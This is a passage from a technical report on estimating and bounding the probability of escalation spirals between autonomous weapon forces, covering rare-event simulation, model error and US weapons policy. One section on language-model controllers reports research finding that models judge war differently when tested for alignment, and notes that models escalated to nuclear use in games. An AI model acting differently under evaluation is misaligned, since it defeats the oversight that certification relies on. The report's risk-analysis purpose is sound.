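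To separate these causes, an analyst could run many games with each of the eight combinations of two player models, two prompts and two adjudicators. An engagement simulator makes this easier because it calculates whether a missile hits, so no language model has to decide that. The prompt should then be the one the force would use, because the prompt is part of the policy and an estimate for the same model with another prompt may be badly wrong.

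### Exposing failures and certifying safety

Critics object that such games can expose a failure but can't certify that a model is safe. One reason is the small samples, which more runs would fix. A harder problem is that models may behave differently in a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect for judgements about war. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Whether a model launches or holds back in such a game may not predict what it would do in a real command system. Jensen and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that any model is suited to nuclear decisions.

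Another objection, from an essay in War on the Rocks, is that wargames exist to study how people think, so a game between models is not a wargame. The essay accepts that such games can help researchers understand the models, which is the analyst's aim when both forces are automated.

Others defend the games on practical grounds. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and concluded that more safety research is needed because military organisations already use language models in these games. League and Dawson argue that if AI is going to inform security decisions, people need to see how those decision processes perform under stress. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that the technology could open analytical games to people outside the military, and War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication,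 describes seminars that used it to speed up adjudication.

The critics are right that an estimate can't certify a model, but it can still be useful. If a model starts a spiral in 2 percent of simulated encounters, its developers have a problem to fix, whatever the model might do outside the simulation. A very low estimate is much weaker evidence, because it is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in a real encounter.

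### Copying a transcript

If spirals are rare, multilevel splitting is a natural choice because a program can copy a transcript and let the model continue each copy differently. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses its most probable token, so only the simulator's noise can make the copies differ. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with the probability the network gives it.

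Besides both sides' transcripts, the saved state must include any private notes that a model rereads later.

In the two-force example, splitting needed about 34,000 partial runs, compared with 137 million full runs for naive Monte Carlo. At 37,000 words per full game, splitting could reduce the total from 5 trillion words to at most 1.3 billion.

Sudden escalation makes it harder to choose a score. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an action at 80 on the ladder, well below any use of nuclear weapons, and on the next turn chose a nuclear campaign at 725. A score based on the actions so far would have rated that run as harmless until it was too late to copy it. Asking the model for 20 possible next moves at each saved state and counting the escalatory ones might give a better score, but it multiplies the computation required. Announced intentions are a poor substitute because Claude's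 actions at higher levels of escalation often went beyond what it had announced.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also reuses partial transcripts. It repeatedly cuts a transcript at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest, steering successive transcripts towards a chosen score. This takes many attempts. When *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) used this method for one estimate, it needed 128,000 transcripts and 1.38 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

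### Changing the probabilities of words

An analyst using importance sampling can make a model more aggressive, but then needs the probability of every token under both the original and the altered model. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only some of them, and an adversary reveals none.

A long transcript can make the weights degenerate. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the target and proposal probabilities averages 0.001 per word. Over 37,000 words the total is 37, so by the e^K rule from the section on importance sampling, the analyst would need about e^37 runs, or 10 quadrillion. Altering only the word that states the final decision would keep the weights manageable, but if the model has already concluded that it should hold fire, that word is almost certain, and forcing a different one produces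 transcripts that the unaltered model would hardly ever write.

The method is more practical for a single reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes harmful replies more likely by activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers inside the network as it runs. It then adjusts the altered model to stay closer to the original so the weights vary less.

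The cross-entropy method carries over similarly. Its refitting step becomes fine-tuning, or further training, on the weighted transcripts of the elite runs. A few dozen transcripts are very few for a network with billions of parameters, so the altered model could simply memorise them. Most analysts will find it easier to leave the models unchanged and alter the simulator's false alarms and message delays, so that the probabilities of the models' choices cancel out of the weights.

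### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have tested rare-event methods on language models, though on much simpler tasks than a battle. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random input text makes a small model produce one particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, and they ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

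They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with activation extrapolation, which needs no such inputs. The better form of activation extrapolation records the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so n records give n² artificial ones. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty for an error was

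p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat naive sampling.

That ranking depended on a correction that an analyst could not normally make. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities of other tokens, because importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, which incurs an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment and found that activation extrapolation did better than importance sampling. They also applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the network's internal numbers. When the penalty treated high and low errors about equally, this method was the most accurate for two of the three models and roughly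 tied for the third. When the penalty was much heavier for low estimates, activation extrapolation beat it because activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

This work does not yet provide a method for whole encounters. It estimated the probability of a single output token at temperature 0, in models with at most four layers.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. They measured the probability p that each query produces a harmful answer and looked at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. They converted each one to a score,

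ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives the forecast.

An analyst could do this with simulated situations instead of queries. Suppose a model fires wrongly in 1 of every 10,000 replies to the most dangerous of 100 situations, and in 1 of every 1,000 replies to the most dangerous of 1,000 situations. If p is the probability that a reply is a wrong shot, this tenfold increase in the number of situations multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the model will fire wrongly in about 2 percent of replies to the most dangerous of 100,000 situations.

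In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. They report that 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 percent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. About a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low.

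The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. It can miss a separate cause that is absent from the sample, such as the shared sensor fault. It predicts only the chance of one bad reply, which may not provoke a response, so the analyst would still need to simulate what follows.

### New versions

An estimate is no longer valid once the model version changes. *Institutional Red-Teaming (2026)*, which tested seven models in a simple three-player game, warns that newer versions may behave differently and therefore makes re-certification a condition of any certificate. Even closely related models can behave very differently. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, with the English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 28 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

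The same applies to a change in the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning the model may do. The analyst should record all of these with the estimate and, if possible, keep a copy of the model's weights, because a company may withdraw or update a model it hosts. Transcripts that led to a spiral under the old version are still useful for finding problems in the new one. The analyst can't use them alone to estimate the probability of a spiral under the new version, because the new model might almost never produce the earlier parts of those transcripts itself.

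## Checking the estimate and turning it into a bound

A rare-event program with a bug still produces an estimate and usually reports a small relative error. No record of real spirals exists to check the estimate against, but an analyst can catch many mistakes by testing the program on problems whose answers can be found another way.

### A known answer

The analyst can start by running the two-force example inside the full engagement simulator. To do this, the analyst replaces both control programs with a rule that draws a Poisson number with mean 0.5 for each shot by the other side and fires that many shots back. The analyst doesn't change the code that links each engagement to its parent, saves states, computes weights and decides when an exchange is over. The estimate should be 7.3 in 10 million.

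Detecting small bugs requires a precise test. If the program fails to count the trigger, a chain needs 51 engagements instead of 50 to qualify, and the answer falls by a fifth, to 5.8 in 10 million. A test with a relative error of 10 percent could easily miss that drop. Using about 100,000 tilted runs instead of 10,000 reduces the relative error to about 3 percent, which is enough to detect the drop.

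Importance sampling can be checked against a second known value, because the average weight over all runs, including those without a spiral, is in theory exactly 1. With the forces tilted to a response ratio of 0.98, the average over 10,000 complete runs should be within about 0.013 of 1 in 95 percent of cases. If the program omitted the factor for quiet scans in the earlier radar example, the average weight over 100 scans would be about 0.017, an obvious error. The test is less useful when a run has thousands of altered draws, because the weights then degenerate.

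### Making spirals common

The、true probability is not known for the real control programs, but the analyst can check the rare-event method against naive Monte Carlo on a less rare event, most simply by lowering the limit. In the two-force example, a chain of 20 engagements has a probability of about 820 in a million, which naive Monte Carlo can estimate with a relative error of 10 percent in about 122,000 runs. If the rare-event method has the same relative error, the two estimates should differ by more than about 28 percent only one time in twenty.

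This test can pass even when the estimate at 50 engagements is badly wrong. The shared sensor fault from the section on importance sampling turns 3 triggers in a million into spirals. At a limit of 20, it raises the true probability from 820 to 823 in a million, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of runs. At a limit of 40, it raises the probability from 6.8 to 9.8 in a million, which is easier to notice, but naive Monte Carlo needs about 10 million runs to measure a probability that small with a relative error of 10 percent. The analyst should therefore compare the estimates at several limits, up to the highest the computing budget allows.

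### Repeating the whole procedure

The relative error that a program calculates from its own runs can be far too small, so the interval should come from independent repetitions. Each one starts from scratch with new seeds and includes the learning rounds and the choice of levels. If R repetitions have an average of p̄ and a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent interval is

p̄ ± t s / √R

where t is 2.26 for ten repetitions. In the two-force example, ten repetitions with a relative error of 10 percent each give an interval of about 7 percent either side of the average.

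An outlier among the repetitions deserves more attention than all the others. With the sensor fault in the model and 10,000 tilted runs per repetition, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of the ten repetitions contains the fault. When that happens, usually nine estimates are close to 0.7 in a million and the tenth is about 100 in a million. The average is then 11 in a million, with an interval from −12 to 33 in a million. That interval is useless as a description of p, but it clearly shows that the proposal leaves out something important.

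The other 74 percent of the time, all ten repetitions agree on a wrong estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of error occurs with a one-sided proposal like the one Beck and Zuev tried. If the input is one draw from a standard normal distribution and the event is that the draw lands far out on either side, the estimate settles on the probability of only the side that the proposal covers, and the error calculated from the runs stays small.

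A numerical example using their formulas shows how large the error can be. Let the event be a draw above 4 or below −3, which has a probability of 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the lower side. A proposal centred on 4 gives an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low, even though the reported relative error from 10,000 runs is 2 percent. Under this proposal, a draw below −3 would occur about once in 780 billion runs, and its weight would be at least 485 million.

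### Two methods

Different methods tend to miss different routes to escalation. Splitting has trouble with sudden jumps, and importance sampling has trouble with routes that remain rare under the proposal distribution. Suppose importance sampling gives 0.7 in a million and splitting gives 1.6 in a million, each with a relative error of 10 percent. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

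If the splitting and importance sampling estimates disagree, the analyst should not average them. The analyst should calculate the weight that each spiral found by splitting would have had under the importance sampling proposal. If some weights are thousands of times larger than the rest, those spirals belong to a route that the proposal hardly ever produces, and their common features show what to add to it. Until someone has explained the disagreement, the higher estimate is safer to use, because a missed route usually makes an estimate too low.

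Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they are a good check on each other only if they would fail for different reasons. Here both can miss the sensor fault, since neither method makes it more common. With 10,000 tilted runs and 5,700 splitting runs from the trigger, there is a 95 percent chance that the fault appears in none of them and both methods give about 0.7 in a million.

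### Statistical bounds

Someone who has to approve a weapon usually needs an upper limit more than a best estimate. A statistical bound covers sampling error, which is the chance variation in which runs came up. The simplest bound is the rule of three, which says that if n naive runs contain no spirals, the 95 percent upper limit on the spiral probability is 3/n. The limit rises to 4.7/n with one spiral and 6.3/n with two.

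An upper limit from importance sampling is reliable only if the runs have sampled every important route to escalation. On that assumption, the ten repetitions of the two-force example would give an upper limit of about 0.77 in a million. If the proposal left a cause's probability unchanged, 10,000 tilted runs are no more likely to include that cause than 10,000 ordinary ones. If the cause never occurs in them, the rule of three limits its probability only to 3 in 10,000, about 400 times the estimate.

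An unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5 percent of the time, because otherwise its average would be above the true value. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95 percent lower limit on p, however uneven the weights are. Without assumptions about the routes, no similar rule gives an upper limit, because an estimate can be far too low almost every time and still be right on average.

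### Chernoff and Lundberg bounds

A mathematical bound is a proof, without sampling, that the probability in the model can't exceed some value. For the two-force example, the proof starts from the fact that a chain can reach 50 engagements only if the first 49 provoke at least 49 responses between them. Their total number of responses, K, has a Poisson distribution with mean 49m.

A Chernoff bound limits the chance that such a total is large. For any positive θ, the quantity e^(θK) is at least e^(49θ) whenever K is at least 49. Its average is therefore at least e^(49θ) times the probability of that happening, so

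p ≤ P(K ≥ 49) ≤ e^(49m(e^θ − 1)) / e^(49θ)

The right side is smallest when e^θ = 1/m, which gives

p ≤ (m e^(1−m))^49

With m = 0.5, the bound is 0.824^49, or 7.8 in 100,000, which is about 100 times the true value. With m = 0.8, the bound is 32 percent and the true value is 1 percent. The bound is loose because it ignores most of the ways a chain can die out before its 49th engagement. It still has the right trend. With m = 0.5, each engagement added to the limit multiplies the bound by 0.824, and for long chains the true probability falls at nearly the same rate.

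Lundberg's bound comes from insurance and limits the chance that a total which tends to fall ever climbs above a given height. If X is the change in one step, and θ is the positive number for which the average of e^(θX) is 1, the probability of ever climbing by u is at most e^(−θu). For two forces, the total could be the number of unanswered engagements. Drawing the responses to one engagement removes it from the total and adds a Poisson number of new ones, so θ solves

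m(e^θ − 1) = θ

With m = 0.5, θ is 1.256. A run starts with one unanswered engagement, so the probability that ten are ever unanswered at once is at most e^(−9θ), or 1.2 in 100,000. This bounds the intensity of the exchange, which may matter more to a crew than its duration.

Karim and colleagues prove a bound of this type for mutually exciting insurance claims, as a by-product of proving that importance sampling is efficient. Both results use the fact that, under their proposal, the weight of any run that ends in ruin is below a value that shrinks exponentially as the reserve grows. The probability of an event can't exceed the largest weight among the runs where it occurs, so a proposal with provably small weights gives an upper bound without any simulation.

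### Supermartingale certificates

The Chernoff and Lundberg bounds are special cases of a more flexible tool. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the simulation's state that satisfies three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as a spiral.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

The probability of a spiral is then at most the value of V at the trigger, because the average of V over all runs can't rise above that value, and V reaches at least 1 in every run that spirals.

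For the two-force example with m = 0.5, let j be the number of engagements whose responses the program has drawn, and let u be the number still unanswered. A valid certificate is

V = 0.824^(49−j) × 2^(u−1)

At the trigger, j is 0 and u is 1, which again gives 7.8 in 100,000. Unlike the Chernoff argument, the third condition does not require m to be constant or the responses to be independent. If k is the number of responses to the next engagement, the condition holds if the average of 2^k is at most 1.65 in every state, whatever has happened before. The bound therefore also covers forces that respond more readily in some situations than in others, as long as they stay within this limit.

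Large salvos easily break the condition, because 2^25 is over 33 million. A force that answers one shot with 25 even once in 40 million engagements would have an average above 1.65. The analyst would then need a different V, which would give a higher bound.

The third condition is the hardest to prove for a detailed simulator with neural networks on both sides, because it has to hold in every state the simulation can reach. Testing it in a million sampled states provides evidence, but a single untested state where it fails badly can make the bound wrong. An analyst could instead prove a bound for a simplified model, but would then have to show that the simplified forces are at least as prone to escalate as the detailed ones.

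### Certifiable importance sampling

Arief's team designed a two-stage method for systems whose inner workings nobody can analyse. It is meant to give an upper bound on the probability instead of the probability itself.

In the first stage, the analyst collects runs with any rare-event method, such as cross-entropy or splitting, and labels each as a failure or not. The analyst then trains a neural network on these runs to separate dangerous inputs from safe ones. Next, the program shifts the network's cutoff until every input classed as safe is provably safe, in a sense explained below. The region classed as dangerous then contains every input that causes a failure, along with some harmless ones.

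The second stage uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged region. The program searches the region for its dominating points, each of which is the most likely input in its own part of the region, until every part is covered. The proposal is a mixture with one component for each point, so it misses no routes within the region. Checking whether a sampled input is in the region requires only the network, so this stage needs no further simulator runs.

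Arief and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result is an upper bound on the true probability p, to within a chosen tolerance. The number of samples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/p. If the neural network learns the boundary poorly, the bound is too high but still valid. They argue that a bound is acceptable because ordinary cross-entropy and splitting have no such guarantee on black-box systems.

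The proof requires a known distribution for the inputs, with tails that are not too heavy, and a property called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if some inputs cause a failure, making any of them more extreme still causes a failure. So if a run is safe, every run whose inputs are all less extreme is safe too. The program uses this to prove that an input is safe.

This assumption is extremely strong, because it lets a single simulation replace millions. Suppose an encounter depends on ten inputs, and the analyst sets each to a value that the input exceeds once in ten million encounters. If a simulation with those values does not spiral, a spiral requires at least one input to exceed its set value, so the probability of a spiral is at most one in a million.

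The two-force example is monotonic, since additional responses never shorten a chain, but real engagements often won't be. For example, an early false alarm might make one side fire too soon, destroy the other side's radar, and end the exchange. To test for monotonicity, the analyst can take known spirals, make one input at a time more extreme, and rerun them. If any of them stops being a spiral, the system isn't monotonic, though no number of successful tests can prove that it is.

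The method also becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. With ten independent inputs, a safe run with every input at its 99th percentile proves that 90 percent of encounters are safe, but with 1,000 it proves this for only about 4 in 100,000. The method therefore works far better for encounters described by a few starting conditions than for those with new sensor noise at every time step.

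### Errors in the model

Every bound so far applies only to the probability of a spiral in the simulation. A robust bound also allows for errors in the simulation itself, which usually matter far more than sampling error when the event is rare.

In the two-force example, if an analyst knows only that m is between 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of a spiral could be anywhere from 7.3 in 10 million to 1 percent, a factor of about 14,000. More data narrows this range slowly. If a log of 800 engagements contains 400 responses, the 95 percent interval for m is about 0.45 to 0.55, but the probability of a spiral still ranges from 4 in 100 million to 8 in a million.

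Knowing m exactly would not determine the probability of a long chain either. Suppose that each engagement provokes exactly one response half of the time and none otherwise. The average is 0.5, but a chain of 50 requires 49 responses in a row, which has a probability of about 2 in a million billion. If the number of responses instead follows a geometric distribution with the same average, large salvos are more common and the probability is about 25 in a million. That is 34 times the Poisson figure, even though the chance that an engagement provokes no response is 67 percent under the geometric distribution and 61 percent under the Poisson.

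A more general bound makes no assumption about which part of the model is wrong. It limits only the total error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of reality from the model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let P be the model, R the true distribution of runs, and D the divergence, which is the average of ln(R(x)/P(x)) over real encounters. Sorting all runs into two groups, spirals and everything else, can't increase the divergence. If r is the true probability of a spiral, it follows that

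r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

With p at 7.3 in 10 million and D at 0.1, the largest r that satisfies this is 0.0115, where the two terms are about 0.1115 and −0.0115. A model error of 0.1 nats per run therefore allows a true probability of about 1.2 percent, nearly 16,000 times the estimate. If the analyst reverses the direction of the divergence by averaging over the model's runs instead of real ones, the same error allows a true probability of 9.5 percent.

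The table shows the result for smaller errors. For comparison, the last column gives the true response ratio at which a model that assumed 0.5 would have an error of the same size.

| Model error per run, in nats | Highest true probability it allows | Equivalent response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 percent | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 0.52 |
| 0.000001 | 2.2 in a million | 0.501 |

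Keeping the bound within about three times the estimate requires a model accurate to within a millionth of a nat, and no combat model could plausibly be that accurate. Errors also add up over independent draws. If a radar gives false alarms in 1.14 percent of scans but the model assumes 1 percent, the error is about 0.0001 nats per scan, or 0.1 nats over 1,000 scans.

The bound is so high because it assumes the worst case, in which the model's entire error consists of underestimating spirals. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.69 is also an error of 0.1 nats, but most of that change affects ordinary encounters, and the probability of a spiral rises only to about 9 in 10,000. If the forces meet often, the worst case is also easy to rule out, since about 260 real encounters without a spiral would be enough to reject a rate of 1.2 percent at the 95 percent level. Before the forces have met, there is no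 such evidence, and if the model could be off by 0.1 nats, an estimate of one in a million can't rule out a probability as high as the bound.

### An unknown opponent

The largest source of model error is the adversary's program. It has no known probability distribution, and the adversary may study the force and choose a program that exploits it. Analysts usually estimate the probability of a spiral against each of a set of opponent models and take the highest as the worst case.

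A reasonable set of opponents might include a copy of the force's own program, several programs written from the adversary's published doctrine, versions with faster and slower reactions, and one trained to provoke a spiral. If the opponents differ only in known probabilities, the same runs can be reused for many of them. In the two-force example, only the weights change with m, so the same 10,000 tilted runs at a ratio of 0.98 give a relative error of about 10 percent or less for every m from 0.5 to 0.8.

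Taking the highest of many estimates causes two statistical problems. First, the upper limit must hold for all opponents at once. With 20 opponents and no spirals in n runs against each, the limit for each is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Second, the highest estimate tends to be high partly by luck. If 20 opponents are equally dangerous and each estimate has a relative error of 10 percent, the highest will be about 19 percent too high on average. Estimating the probability for that opponent again, using only new runs, removes this bias.

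The worst case can also be described in terms of the force alone. If the force responds to each engagement 0.5 times on average, the pair is stable against any opponent that responds fewer than two times on average. This holds regardless of the opponent's software, provided that the averages are the same in every state and neither force provokes itself. A designer who lowers the force's own average to 0.25 doubles the opponent's limit to four.

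The worst case covers only the opponents on the list, however long it is. It excludes tactics the analysts didn't think of, updates the adversary installs later, and a third force that joins in. It also excludes deliberate triggers, because a false alarm rate describes only accidents. An adversary who has learned which radar pattern makes the force fire can produce that pattern at will. The probability per trigger may still be correct in that case, but the adversary chooses how many triggers occur.

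### Risk per year

An official needs to know how often spirals would happen, which is the probability per trigger, p, multiplied by the number of triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that two forces have 10,000 triggers a year. The chance of at least one spiral in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. At m = 0.5 this is about 0.7 percent, or one spiral in 137 years. At m = 0.8 the forces would have about 100 spirals a year.

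| Basis for the figure | Probability per trigger | Expected spirals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, m = 0.5 | 7.3 in 10 million | 0.007 |
| Upper end of the 800-engagement log, m = 0.55 | 7.9 in a million | 0.08 |
| Chernoff bound, m = 0.5 | 7.8 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 naive runs without a spiral | 3 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Exact value, m = 0.8 | 1.0 percent | 100 |
| Model error of 0.1 nats around m = 0.5 | 1.2 percent | 115 |

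Averaging the probability per trigger over the possible values of m before converting it to a yearly probability overstates the chance of at least one spiral. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90 percent chance that m is 0.5 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.8. The average probability per trigger is about 1 in 1,000, which suggests ten spirals a year and makes at least one seem certain. But m is the same for every trigger, so there is a 90 percent chance of a year that almost certainly has no spirals and a 10 percent chance of a year with many. The probability of at least one spiral is therefore about 11 percent.

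### Official requirements

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which may soon change or may already have changed. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, the US senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that compresses testing. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to be public, so the comparison below uses the January 2023 text.

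The 2023 directive contains no numerical limit, so an estimate of 7.3 in 10 million can't pass or fail it as written. It requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. One of the department's under secretaries must oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so numerical limits may exist elsewhere.

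A spiral might not count as an unintended engagement. The directive defines the term as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. (Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 change to this definition potentially troublesome.) In a spiral, every shot may hit an enemy ship or drone that the commander was willing to attack. A battle that nobody wanted could then consist of fifty engagements, none of which the definition counts as unintended.

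Other provisions apply more directly to spirals. Systems must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or ask an operator. Testing must include adaptive adversaries and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. A substantial change in a system's algorithms or the adversary's expected countermeasures requires a new senior review, and would also be a reason to redo an estimate. But operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt from senior review if they target only equipment, even though they are the systems most likely to return fire automatically and therefore to take part in a spiral.

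For system safety, the directive refers to Military Standard 882E, which does have probability classes. The suggested boundaries are probabilities over the life of an item. A hazard is "improbable" below one in a million, "remote" up to one in 1,000, "occasional" up to one in 100, "probable" up to one in 10, and "frequent" above that.

The probability class depends heavily on the denominator. At 7.3 in 10 million per trigger, a spiral looks improbable. Over 20 years with 10,000 triggers a year, the chance of at least one spiral is 14 percent, which falls in the frequent class. If those triggers are spread evenly over 100 ships, each ship's lifetime risk is about 0.15 percent, which is occasional. The standard defines its classes over an item's life, so a per-trigger figure should not be used directly. For software, the standard uses the severity of the possible consequences and how much control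 the software has instead of these probabilities, and requires more rigorous development and testing as both increase.

### What a report must state

A reader can judge an estimate, or repeat it, only if the report states the following:

- The definition of a spiral, including the limit on engagements, the time limit, the quiet period that ends a run, and the number of runs that reached the time limit unfinished.
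- What counts as a trigger, how many triggers the analyst expects per year, and where that number comes from.
- The exact versions of the simulator and both control programs, with the prompt and temperature for a language model.
- The distribution of each source of chance and the data or judgement behind it, especially for extreme values and for errors that occur together.
- Every opponent model in the set, with a separate estimate for each.
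- The method and its settings, the total number of runs including those used for learning, and the effective sample size or the number of original runs from which the final spirals descend.
- The result of every independent repetition, including outliers, and the interval calculated from them.
- The results of the checks: the known answer, the comparison with naive Monte Carlo, and the comparison with a second method.
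- The known routes to a spiral, the share of the probability that each accounts for, and any faults that the analyst knowingly left out.
- For each upper bound, whether it covers sampling error, the whole model or errors in the model, and the assumptions it needs.
- The changes that would make the estimate out of date, such as a software update on either side.
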